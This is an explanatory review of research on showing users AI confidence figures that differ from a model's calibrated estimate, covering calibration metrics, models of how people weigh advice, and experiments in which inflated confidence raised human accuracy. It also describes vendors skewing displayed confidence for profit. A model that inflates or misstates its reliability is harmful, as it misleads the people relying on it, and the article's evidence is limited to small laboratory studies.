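# Showing users an AI confidence that differs from the model's own estimate

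## What does it mean to adjust the confidence an AI displays?

Many AI systems that give advice state how likely each answer is to be right. A program that reads medical images may label a mole benign with 85% confidence, and a chatbot may add "fairly sure" to a reply. The number or phrase the user sees is the displayed confidence. Engineers usually try to make it match the system's track record, so that answers marked 85% are right about 85% of the time. Some researchers have argued that showing a number higher or lower than the track record supports can lead people to better decisions. An adjusted display is one in which the designer has deliberately moved the number away from the best estimate to change what users do.

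### Answer, see the advice, revise

Most of the evidence on this question comes from one kind of experiment. A person answers a problem, sees the AI's answer and its confidence, and then keeps or changes their first answer. Psychologists used this procedure, which they named the judge-advisor framework, to study advice between humans well before anyone applied it to AI (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used this procedure.

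In a typical example, Li and Steyvers (2025, *Beyond Accuracy*) had 110 people watch three-second animations of coloured dots, name the most common of four colours and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Participants then saw an AI's pick and its confidence, could revise their answer and confidence rating, and learned the correct colour at the end of each trial. They were right 55% of the time before the advice and 73% after it.

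Recording a participant's first answer lets researchers see what the advice did. Say a participant picks red, the AI recommends blue, and the participant switches. If the correct answer was red, that is overreliance, following the AI when it is wrong. If the correct answer was blue and the participant had stayed with red, that would be underreliance, rejecting the AI when it is right. Scoring is less clear when the person and the AI make the same mistake. The older scheme that Raees and Papangelis describe counts this as overreliance even though the advice changed nothing, while a newer one leaves the case out, so two studies can report rates of "overreliance" that measure slightly different things.

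### Calibration

A confidence is calibrated when it matches frequency. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Here is an invented AI that has made 200 predictions at three levels of confidence:

| Displayed confidence | Cases | Right answers if calibrated | Right answers in fact | Gap |
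|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 70 | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 40 | 10 points |

The AI's 60% means what it appears to mean. Its 80% and 90% are overconfident, since the display is higher than the actual rate of being right. (An underconfident display errs the other way.)

To boil such a table down to one figure, researchers mostly use the expected calibration error, or ECE. They take the gap in each row, weight it by the row's share of all cases, and add up:

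ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

For the table, this gives 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.075. Perfect calibration would give zero. When an AI produces finer-grained numbers, such as 71.3% and 78.8%, researchers first sort them into bins and treat each bin as a row. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) started with advice that had an ECE of 0.074, which they regarded as roughly calibrated, and then inflated its confidence.

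Real systems' confidence is often off by more than that. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. Among language models, too, a more accurate model isn't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prompted 15 leading models to state their confidence, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

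### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An AI that displays 70% next to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Its table has a single row with a gap of zero, so its ECE is also zero. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to accept, because right and wrong answers get the same number.

The AI that always displays 70% lacks what psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity and forecasters call resolution or discrimination. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and this AI scores 0.5, no better than chance.

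Confidence can separate correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes someone who assigns 100% to every correct answer and 99% to every incorrect one. A user who knew that 99% meant a wrong answer could catch every mistake, but one who took the numbers at face value would accept them all.

The ECE can also change sharply when the displayed numbers barely change. Suppose the AI that always displays 70% instead displays 70.1% for right answers and 69.9% for wrong ones. Hardly anyone would care about the difference. But if the boundary between two bins falls at 70%, the ECE jumps from 0 to about 0.42, because one bin now holds only right answers and the other only wrong ones. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity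 among the measure's defects. A low ECE is decent evidence that users can take the numbers at face value, but it doesn't measure whether the numbers are informative.

People taking an AI's advice do considerably better when its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, at least in a task with coloured dots. Li and Steyvers held the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied only this separation, measured by AUC. Participants finished at 67% accuracy with an AUC of 0.5, and at 69%, 73% and 78% with AUCs of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.99. Another group also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99. The groups were small (21 to 23 people each), and participants got feedback after every trial, which gave them a chance to learn how informative the AI's confidence was. Users outside a laboratory often don't get such feedback.

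This limits what changing the display can do. Suppose a designer replaces each confidence number using a fixed rule that preserves their order, so that 80% becomes 90% and 60% becomes 65%. The AUC does not change. The new numbers contain no more information about which answers are right than the old ones, so if people make better decisions with them, the improvement must come from how people respond to the numbers.

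### Why calibration became the default

Bairaktari and colleagues make a good case for calibration with an example about umbrellas. A calibrated forecast gives a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the other half. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% scores a point for having it on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and so scores on 80% of days. No other response to the same two forecasts does better. For example, leaving the umbrella at home on the 80% days would score on only a fifth of them. The general theorem is that predictions are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone, whatever the decision, could have gained by systematically swapping one action for another.

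The same calibrated probability can serve users who face different decisions, and the software's developers don't need to know anything about those users. One doctor might consider missing a disease four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. If the probability of disease is p, treating is worth it for her when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. Another doctor, whose only treatment is dangerous, might treat only when p is above 85%. If the software displayed 90% when the true probability was 80%, the second doctor would treat patients who were better left alone.

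So a person who reads the number correctly and has no other information makes the best decisions by acting on it. Problems can arise when the person misreads the number or has other information.

One assumption of the argument is that users read the number correctly, so that the perceived probability (the chance a user takes the display to mean) equals the displayed one. But a long line of work in behavioural economics suggests that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work.

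The other assumption is that the person has no information beyond the AI's confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes calibration as the "conventional wisdom" and points out that a simple cutoff on the AI's confidence is optimal when the decision depends on that confidence alone. But a human is usually kept in the process because they have seen something the AI has not. A doctor, for example, has examined the patient, while the software has only the scan.

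Proposals to change the display for the user's benefit generally begin by denying one of these two conditions.

### Four ways to change the number

People use "calibrating" or "adjusting" confidence to describe at least four different practices, and treating them as the same causes much confusion. In an example that fits all of them, an AI predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and a loan officer decides who gets a loan. Of 100 applicants the AI expects to repay, 80 do, so 80% of these predictions are correct.

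Recalibration adjusts an AI's confidence to better match how often it is right. Suppose an overconfident network gives these applicants 90%. Engineers compare its past confidence with its results on a set of held-out cases and fit a correction that turns 90% into 80%. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the confidence, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by the same constant for all cases. A constant of about 1.6 takes 90% to 80%. Nizri and colleagues used a more flexible method, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. On a rain-forecasting model, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 while leaving accuracy at about 80%. Hardly anyone objects to recalibration, but the more accurate number is not better for every purpose. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged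 how likely it was that pictured white blood cells were cancerous. Some saw the original probabilities from a 94%-accurate classifier, which were too cautious for its accuracy, some saw recalibrated ones, and some saw none. When they later worked without the AI, only the people who had seen the overcautious numbers had become better calibrated themselves. This shows that recalibrated numbers may not be best for learners, but it doesn't settle much about advice, because the aim was to teach judgment rather than to support a decision with the AI present.

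A designer can offset users' misreading of probabilities by displaying a number that differs from the calibrated one. In an example from Nizri and colleagues, people treat a displayed 90% as though it meant 80%, so the designer displays 90% to convey a calibrated 80%. The displayed number no longer matches how often the AI is right, but users perceive the correct probability. This works only if the designer has a good model of how users read numbers and users don't differ too much from one another.

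A different kind of adjustment recomputes the number using the person's own confidence. Suppose the loan officer interviews all 100 applicants and records her opinion of each before seeing the AI's. She felt good about 50 of them, and 45 of those repaid. She had doubts about the other 50, and 35 repaid. The AI can now display 90% for the applicants she liked and 70% for the rest. Both numbers differ from the 80% the software would have shown on its own, and both are calibrated, since 90% of the first group and 70% of the second repaid. Calibration that holds within each such group as well as on average is called multicalibration. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use it to construct confidence that rises and falls with the person's own, which they call human-aligned. The officer gets information that rearranging the 80% scores by a fixed rule could not have given her, but she has to commit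 to an opinion first.

Finally, whoever controls the display may change it to serve their own ends. If the software's vendor earns a fee on every loan granted, it profits from displaying 90% when the true figure is 80%, whether or not that helps anyone decide well. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) analyses a sender of this kind, who skews predictions but has to keep the calibration error within a fixed limit.

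The awkward part is that the officer can meet the same 90% for any of these reasons:

| Where the 90% comes from | Applicants who get it | How often the AI is right about them | Whose aims it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, before recalibration | all 100 | 80% | nobody's in particular |
| Offset for misreading | all 100 | 80% | the officer's |
| Recomputed from her own opinion | the 50 she felt good about | 90% | the officer's |
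| Inflated by the vendor | all 100 | 80% | the vendor's |

She can't tell these apart by looking at the screen. With enough repayment records, she could identify the recomputed 90%, because only that figure matches the actual frequency. The records wouldn't help her distinguish the other three, which all have a calibration error of 0.10 on these cases. To tell the correction made for her benefit from the one made for the vendor's, she would have to find out what the designer intended.

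## How do people turn a displayed confidence into a decision?

A designer who changes the displayed confidence has to predict how people will use the new number. Researchers make these predictions with behaviour models, which are formulas that predict a person's final answer from their first answer and the AI's advice. The formulas are usually fitted to past decisions. In some models the displayed confidence affects the predicted answer, and in others it has no effect.

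### Following the AI only when unsure

The simplest model is a threshold rule. People who are surer of their own answer than some cut-off τ keep it, and everyone else takes the AI's answer:

final answer = own answer if own confidence > τ, otherwise the AI's answer

Say the loan officer's cut-off is 70%. She expects an applicant to default, while the AI predicts repayment. She turns the applicant down if she is 75% sure of her own prediction, but follows the AI and grants the loan if she is 65% sure.

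Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, argue that real people are less mechanical than this. They keep the cut-off, but below it they make following the AI a matter of chance. The chance depends on how often the AI has contradicted the person when the person felt sure:

chance of following = 1 − share of confident cases in which the AI disagrees

Suppose the officer felt sure about 100 applicants and the AI disagreed with her on 20 of them. When she is unsure, she follows the AI 80% of the time. If the AI is right in 75% of those unsure cases and she is right in 50%, her final decisions are right in 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70% of them. If the AI instead disagrees with her on 40 of the 100, and is right every time, she follows it only 60% of the time when unsure, and her accuracy on the unsure cases drops to 65%. In this model she never takes advice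 when she feels sure, so the AI's correct disagreements don't fix her confident mistakes, and they make her less likely to follow it when she is unsure.

Amin and colleagues did not fit this model to observed reliance, so nobody knows how well it describes real people. They collected 4,644 labels for 500 images, used agreement among the labellers as a stand-in for a person's confidence, and drew each cut-off at random between 60% and 80%. When simulated people followed the rule, accuracy was 75% with the best system and 69% with an AI trained in the usual way, but whether that gain is believable depends on how realistic the rule is.

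For anyone interested in displays, the larger gap is that the AI's confidence does not appear in either formula. An AI that displays 55% and one that displays 99% get the same predicted response, and adjusting the number would be pointless. Vodrahalli and colleagues consider a variant in which it does matter. A person follows the AI only if its displayed confidence beats their own by some margin ε:

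follow the AI if own confidence + ε < displayed confidence

If people follow an AI only when its displayed confidence exceeds their own by more than 10 points, someone who is 70% sure ignores an AI that displays 75% and follows one that displays 81%. Vodrahalli and colleagues use this kind of rule to work out in theory when displaying a false confidence could help, but they do not claim that it describes their participants.

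### How far people move toward advice

Many judgments are not a choice between two answers. When people estimate a quantity, psychologists who study advice measure how far they move:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a glass holds 100 coins, hears 200 from an adviser and settles on 124 has given the advice a weight of 0.24. A weight of 0 means ignoring it, and a weight of 1 means adopting it outright.

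In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) asked 50 people to estimate the number of coins in photographs. Participants gave advice an average weight of 0.24, close to what earlier studies had found. That looks too low, because when two people estimate equally well and make independent errors, the best policy is to average their guesses, which means a weight of 0.5. In the sixth trial, participants' first estimates fell short of the true count by 177 coins on average. After seeing advice that was never more than 20% off, they still fell short by 113.

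Wang and Du attribute the low weight people give advice to their confidence in themselves and their lack of trust in the adviser. Questionnaire scores for the two, each on a scale from 0 to 6, together accounted for about half of the variation in weight (R² = 0.51). The weight was about 0.07 lower for each extra point of self-confidence and about 0.08 higher for each extra point of trust. Experiments that changed confidence or trust directly gave results in the same direction. People gave advice a weight of 0.45 when the photographs were blurred and 0.36 when they were clear. They gave it 0.51 when they believed it came from an expert and 0.20 when they believed it came from a novice.

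The advisers in these studies were not AI systems, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people also responded too little to an AI's predictions. They did so mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information and, to a lesser degree, because they underrated the AI. Displaying a higher confidence might offset people's overconfidence in their own information, but it would misstate the AI's reliability, which they had judged more accurately. People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and weight on advice does not measure effort.

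An average weight can also differ from almost every individual's weight. Wang and Du cite earlier work in which people's adjustments formed three clusters: no change, a move of roughly halfway, and full adoption. If six of ten people ignore the advice, three move halfway and one adopts it fully, their average weight is 0.25, but none of them has a weight near 0.25. Since the advice in these studies came without any confidence attached, we cannot infer from the weights what effect a change in displayed confidence would have.

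### Whether people move at all, and how far

The clusters suggest that people first decide whether to respond and then decide how much. Vodrahalli and colleagues built their model on that division. They collected 7,871 decisions on four tasks, with 49 to 79 people on each. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level from census data. They moved a pointer along a scale between the two possible answers to show which they chose and how sure they were. Then a marker showed the advice, and they could move the pointer again. Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time but got no feedback on individual questions. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier human participants.

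People moved the pointer about half the time: in 56% of cases for cities, 52% for paintings, 48% for incomes and 35% for sarcasm. Vodrahalli and colleagues call a person who moves "activated". Their model has two small neural networks, one for each stage:

final answer = first answer, with probability 1 − p
final answer = revised answer, with probability p

The activation network estimates p and the integration network estimates the revised answer, both from the same twelve inputs. Five describe the situation: the person's confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the person and the advice agree, and each confidence multiplied by +1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement. The other seven describe the person: age, sex, education, socioeconomic status, programming experience, how often they use AI, and whether they expect the AI or an average person to do better at the task.

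In an invented example, a person is 60% sure that a painting is Baroque and is advised, with 90% confidence, that it is Renaissance. Suppose the activation network gives a 70% chance that the person responds to the advice, and the integration network predicts that someone who responds will end up 65% sure of Renaissance. Then 30% of such people stay 60% sure of Baroque, and 70% switch to Renaissance. The average belief in Renaissance is 57.5%, which would not show that some people switched and others never moved.

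On people left out of the training data, the activation network distinguished cases in which people moved from cases in which they didn't with an AUC above 0.81 (chance is 0.5). The integration network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved (R² = 0.73), with a typical error of about 12 percentage points. These are good results for predicting human behaviour, but the 73% covers only the cases in which people moved, so it overstates how well the two stages together would predict a final answer.

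People change their answers most when confident advice contradicts them. When the advice agrees with them, they change most if they are unsure and the advice is confident. The activation network also predicts the most responses when the advice is confidently wrong, because most participants were right on most questions, so wrong advice usually contradicted them. A higher displayed confidence therefore increases the influence of the AI's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Whether people benefit depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them.

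Vodrahalli and colleagues then used the model to choose a new display, and they acknowledge what it omits. It assumes that people do not change during the study. None of the four tasks required experts, and on all of them the advice was more accurate than the average participant, so the model is of little use for advisers that are less accurate than their users.

### What people take the number to mean

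The two-stage model goes directly from the displayed number to the response, without estimating what the person thought the number meant. The linear log-odds curve is a model of that missing step. Log-odds put 50% at zero, 90% at about 2.2 and 10% at about −2.2. The curve assumes that perceived and displayed probabilities lie on a straight line when both are on this scale:

log-odds of perceived probability = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

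The intercept b is baseline trust. Raising it makes every displayed number seem higher. The slope w is sensitivity, or how differently the person treats a displayed 60% and a displayed 90%. Someone who takes the numbers at face value has b = 0 and w = 1.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, estimated the curve from 200 people who each judged 50 answers. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI had picked and how confident it was, and said whether the AI was correct. Then they learned whether they were right. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. At the start, before any feedback, the average intercept was 0.60 and the average slope 0.69. For a displayed 70%, with log-odds of 0.85, the formula gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 = 1.18, which converts back to 77%. The same calculation for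 other displays gives:

| Displayed confidence | Perceived probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 70% | 77% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 98% |

The two columns are equal at about 87%. Below that point people trust the AI more than its displayed confidence warrants, and above it they trust it slightly too little. To convey 80% to these people, a designer would have to display about 76%. Other research uses the weighting function of prospect theory, an economic theory of risky choice, to describe how people misread probabilities.

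Understating the number seems to conflict with the evidence that people give advice too little weight, but the participants in this experiment had no useful opinion of their own to give up. People may trust an AI's number more than they should and still prefer their own answer. We can't tell from the curve whether this is so, because it doesn't include people's own answers.

The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' decisions, against 50% for guessing, and its pseudo-R², which measures improvement over guessing and is zero when there is none, was 0.45. To get this fit, Li and Steyvers also let the curve's intercept and slope shift after each piece of feedback, and they estimated six parameters for every person. Starting slopes varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Given an average intercept, a person whose slope was one standard deviation above average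 would read a displayed 90% as near certainty, while a person one standard deviation below average would read it as about 14%.

Calling the result a perceived probability is also problematic, because nobody asked participants what they thought 70% meant. Under the model, a person who perceives a 77% chance will answer "correct" 77% of the time. But someone could read 70% accurately and accept every answer that is more likely right than wrong, which is the sensible policy here. That person would accept every answer marked 70%, and the fitted curve would put their perceived probability near 100%. The curve therefore combines how people read a number with how they choose. A designer who wants to correct only the reading would need to measure the two separately.

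### When nobody records a first answer

Outside experiments, an AI's suggestion is often on the screen from the beginning, so when a doctor agrees with it, it may have persuaded her, or she may have reached the same diagnosis alone. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a way to estimate this "latent reliance", which can't be observed directly.

Sixty people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as "dog" and "truck". In some blocks of trials the AI's advice appeared beside the photograph, and in others it was switched off. The unaided blocks showed how skilled each person was and how hard each image was. From these the model estimates θ, the chance that this person would have got this image right alone:

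log-odds of θ = discrimination of image × ability of person − difficulty of image

(An image with high discrimination is one that separates skilled people from unskilled ones.) The model then assumes that people who agree with the AI keep their answer, and that people who disagree switch with probability α. When the AI is right:

chance of a right final answer = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Suppose a person gets an image right 40% of the time alone and 70% of the time with correct advice. The advice raised their accuracy by 30 of a possible 60 points, so α is 0.5. If the advice were wrong, the same person would abandon half of their right answers, and their accuracy would fall to 20%.

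The probability of switching comes from a table with a cell for each combination of the person's confidence (low, medium or high), the AI's confidence (four ranges) and which of three AIs was helping. A hierarchical Bayesian method estimates each person's table while drawing it toward the group average, which prevents extreme estimates in cells with little data. People switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and they switched more readily for the more accurate AIs. Another 75 people worked in the usual order, answering before they saw any advice, so Tejeda and colleagues could count their switches directly. These people showed the same pattern, though the sizes of the effects differed somewhat, which is good evidence that the method captures something real about how people switch.

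To maximise accuracy, participants would have had to always take the advice in some cells and never in the others, much as the threshold rule prescribes. Their switching was more graded, but their average strategies still ranked between the 87th and 97th percentiles of randomly generated ones. Random strategies are a weak comparison, though, and the participants got feedback after every trial.

When Tejeda and colleagues used the model to predict trials they had held back, it followed all the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped. The model requires answers that people gave without the AI, which a hospital or bank may not want to collect, and it doesn't account for how a person's strategy develops over time.

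### Predicting responses to displays nobody has shown

A model of how people use AI advice can fit past decisions well and still predict poorly how they will respond to a new display, because confidence is usually higher on easy questions. The advice that Vodrahalli and colleagues used was more confident on easy questions by design, and every participant saw nearly the same advice on a given question. People may have followed advice shown at 95% partly because they already found the answer obvious. An inflated display breaks the link between confidence and easiness by showing 95% on a question that would have shown 75%. Including the person's own confidence as an input to the model removes some of this problem, but probably not all. A cleaner method would show different people the same question with randomly chosen confidences and compare their answers.

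In simulation, the two-stage model predicted that inflating the displayed confidence would raise the rate at which people responded by about 9 points. When Vodrahalli and colleagues showed the inflated numbers to new American participants, the rate rose by 3.3% on average. Among British participants on two of the tasks, it rose by about 14 points. The model got the direction right both times, but its estimate of the size was well off.

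A display must also work for people the researchers never studied. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested their networks on new participants, whereas Tejeda and colleagues tested theirs on new trials by the same participants, which is an easier task. Even an accurate model of the average user can lead to a display that harms some users if everyone sees the same one. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and its displayed confidence is inflated to 81%. One user is right 70% of the time, feels 70% sure, and follows the AI only when its confidence is at least 10 points higher. The inflated display leads this user to take the better advice. Another user is right 78% of the time, feels 78% sure, and follows the AI whenever it seems at all more confident, so the same display leads this user to give up a better answer for a worse one. *Mix and Match* accounts for such differences by modeling the population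 as a mixture of several types of decision-maker, each with its own way of relying on the AI.

A model fitted to people using one AI may make wrong predictions about people using another. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers gave 135 people one of three AIs and either showed or hid its confidence. With the most accurate AI, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% and cut the odds of switching by 30%. With the least accurate AI, showing confidence lowered the odds of a correct answer by 23% and raised the odds of switching by 56%. The least accurate AI was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of low accuracy and poor calibration.

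People's trust also changes as they use a system. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) treats trust as a hidden state that changes from one decision to the next and determines whether the person relies on the AI. This model predicted reliance better than the alternatives tested. The log-odds curve also shifts with experience, so a display tuned to people's first reactions may no longer suit them by the fiftieth case.

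*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* predicts how well people and AI will perform together without modelling how people think. Its predictions were accurate for ways of combining them that had not been used to build the predictions. The best arrangement it found lets the AI decide alone when it is confident and gives uncertain cases to people, with the AI's prediction fully disclosed. The method's accuracy is encouraging for designers, but it is weak evidence about how people would respond to an altered confidence.

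## Can an overstated confidence make people more accurate?

The best-known evidence that overstated confidence can make people more accurate comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues. They used their two-stage model of how people respond to advice to design an inflated confidence display, then tested it on 300 new people. Participants who saw the inflated numbers were a few percentage points more accurate than those who saw the original, roughly calibrated ones. However, the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it on all four tasks, so following it more often for any reason was likely to help them.

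### How the display changes the number

The display applies a straight-line rule to the AI's log-odds:

log-odds of displayed confidence = α × log-odds of the AI's confidence + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the number is unchanged. The confidence here always refers to the answer the AI recommends, so on a question with two options it is never below 50%. Since neither α nor β can be negative, the displayed number can't fall below 50% either, and the AI never appears to recommend the other answer.

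Take α = 1 and β = 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A confidence of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 4.1 to 1, or 80%. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 10.9 to 1, or 92%. The same sum for other values gives:

| AI's confidence | Displayed confidence | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% | 23 points |
| 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 70% | 86% | 16 points |
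| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

Raising β increases the displayed confidence most for the least reliable advice. Raising α does little to advice near 50%, because α multiplies the log-odds. With α = 2 and β = 0, 51% becomes 52%, 60% becomes 69% and 90% becomes 99%. With α below 1 and β at zero, the formula would instead understate the AI's confidence.

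### Fitting the two numbers

Vodrahalli and colleagues chose α and β by running the decisions they had recorded through the behaviour model. Each record included the person's first answer, the advice and the correct answer. A trial pair of values changes the advice, the model predicts how likely the person is to respond to the changed advice and what their final answer would be, and a formula scores the result. The computer then adjusts α and β in the direction that improves the average score, and repeats.

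The score is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the final answer gives to the correct option. Lower scores are better. Someone 80% sure of the right answer gets 0.22, someone 60% sure of it gets 0.51, and someone 80% sure of the wrong answer gets 1.61. The fit therefore favors greater confidence in right answers as well as more right answers.

In the painting example from the last section, someone who was 60% sure of Baroque had a 70% chance of responding to the AI's advice of Renaissance, and would then be 65% sure of Renaissance. Suppose an inflated display raises the chance of responding to 80% and the resulting confidence to 70%. If the painting is from the Renaissance, the expected loss falls from 0.58 to 0.47. If it is Baroque, the loss rises from 0.89 to 1.07. Because the increase is larger than the decrease, inflation reduces the average loss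 only if the AI is right in more than about 62% of such cases.

The best fit had a large β, which makes the curve jump at 50%. With β = 1, an AI that leans 51% towards Renaissance displays 74% for Renaissance, and one that leans 51% towards Baroque displays 74% for Baroque. Vodrahalli and colleagues interpret the jump as a sign that advice doesn't help people until its confidence reaches a certain level. Their participants tended to ignore weak advice, changing their answers far more often when the AI's confidence was in the 80s than when it was between 60% and 70%, according to *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Because of the jump, users can no longer see when the AI is nearly guessing.

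Vodrahalli and colleagues also altered the recorded advice so that it was right 75% or 85% of the time, instead of 79%, and refitted the curve. The three curves were similar. The same curve applies to everyone, so the designer needs the personal details in the behaviour model only for fitting.

### What happened in the trials

The simulations came first. Applying each fitted curve to the model's simulated people gave these gains over the original display:

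| Accuracy of the advice | Gain in final accuracy | Gain in confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.7 points | 0.097 |
| 79% | 1.9 points | 0.114 |
| 85% | 3.1 points | 0.131 |

The confidence measure runs from −1 (certain of the wrong answer) to +1 (certain of the right one). The gain in accuracy shrinks quickly as the advice gets worse. In the data Vodrahalli and colleagues used for fitting, people were right between 64% and 73% of the time on their own, so an adviser that is right 75% of the time is barely more accurate than they are.

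In the American trial, 50 people did each of the four tasks and were randomly shown either the original or the inflated advice. Advice helped everyone, and inflated advice helped more on nearly all the tasks. Stanford HAI puts the extra accuracy at about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. Gains were larger on the tasks with the most accurate advice, art (90%) and cities (87%), than on sarcasm and census incomes (78% each). Vodrahalli and colleagues give only one significance test for the American data alone, and it is for confidence in the right answer (p = 0.000004), not accuracy.

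They then tested the curve fitted to Americans on people in the United Kingdom, again with 50 per task, but only for art and cities. With the inflated advice, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher on art, 1.7 points higher on cities, and 5.2 points higher for the two together. When they pooled both countries, the differences in accuracy (p = 0.009) and confidence (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹) were significant.

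This is fairly good evidence that the effect on accuracy is positive, but poor evidence of its size. Each task had 32 questions, so 8.5 points is between two and three questions per person and 1.7 points is about half a question, with roughly 25 people per display. Two thirds of the pooled participants did the art or cities tasks, where the advice was best, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about tasks where the adviser is only slightly better than the user.

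### A constant number did as well

An extra experiment in the appendix makes it less clear why the fitted curve worked. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave the art task to 100 more Americans, who each saw the original advice, the fitted curve, or the same confidence beside every painting, either about 75% or about 97%. The constant confidences gave no information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong.

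| Display | People | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain, adjusted for first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted curve | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always about 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always about 97% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The last column doesn't match the two before it because its gains are adjusted for differences in skill between the groups before they saw any advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues sorted decisions into 21 bins by the person's first answer, calculated the gain within each bin and averaged the results. This gives rare first answers as much weight as common ones, which makes the adjusted gains larger than the unadjusted ones. Without the adjustment, the fitted curve beat the original display by 2.6 points.

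On either measure, a display that always read 97% did about as well as one fitted to thousands of decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues still prefer the fitted curve because more people responded to it (77% against 71% on the adjusted figures). With about 25 people in a group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. But the simplest reading is that inflating the confidence worked by getting people to follow an accurate AI more often, and the exact shape of the curve mattered little.

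The AI's advice was right about 90% of the time on art, and none of the four groups was that accurate. If accuracy on these paintings were all that mattered, the best design would use the AI's answers alone, since the experiment gave participants no information that the AI lacked.

### When a push towards the AI pays off

Suppose an AI answers 200 two-option questions with 60% confidence and gets 120 right, so the 60% is calibrated. The people it advises feel 60% sure of their own answers. They follow the AI if its displayed confidence is at least 10 points above their own and ignore it otherwise, so they ignore a displayed 60% and follow a displayed 80%.

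If these people are only guessing, they get 100 of the 200 right on their own. Displaying the overstated 80% makes them follow the AI and raises their score to 120, because they use useful advice they would otherwise have ignored.

If the people still feel 60% sure but are right on 140 of the 200 questions, the same inflated display lowers their score to 120. The AI is as accurate and well calibrated as before.

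| | People right on 100 | People right on 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Display 60%, which they ignore | 100 right | 140 right |
| Display 80%, which they follow | 120 right | 120 right |

The AI is the same in both columns, so a designer who knows only the AI's record can't tell whether inflating its confidence will help. That depends on whether the AI or the person is right more often when they disagree. In the second column, if they disagree on 100 questions, the AI is right on 40 and the person on 60, so each switch to the AI's answer is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

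The four tasks differ in the same way. If the AI and the person make their mistakes independently, their separate accuracies determine how often the AI is right when they disagree:

| Task | Person alone | Advice | Advice right when they disagree | Net gain from 100 extra switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 64% | 90% | 84% | 67 answers |
| Cities | 71% | 87% | 74% | 47 answers |
| Census | 70% | 78% | 60% | 20 answers |
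| Sarcasm | 73% | 78% | 57% | 14 answers |

These are rough figures. The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers, so its mistakes were not independent of theirs, and the people persuaded by a higher number aren't a random sample. Still, the ranking fits the finding that tasks with more accurate advice gained more. The margin is thin on sarcasm, where the adviser was only about five points more accurate than the people. If the adviser were slightly less accurate than its users, the last column would be negative.

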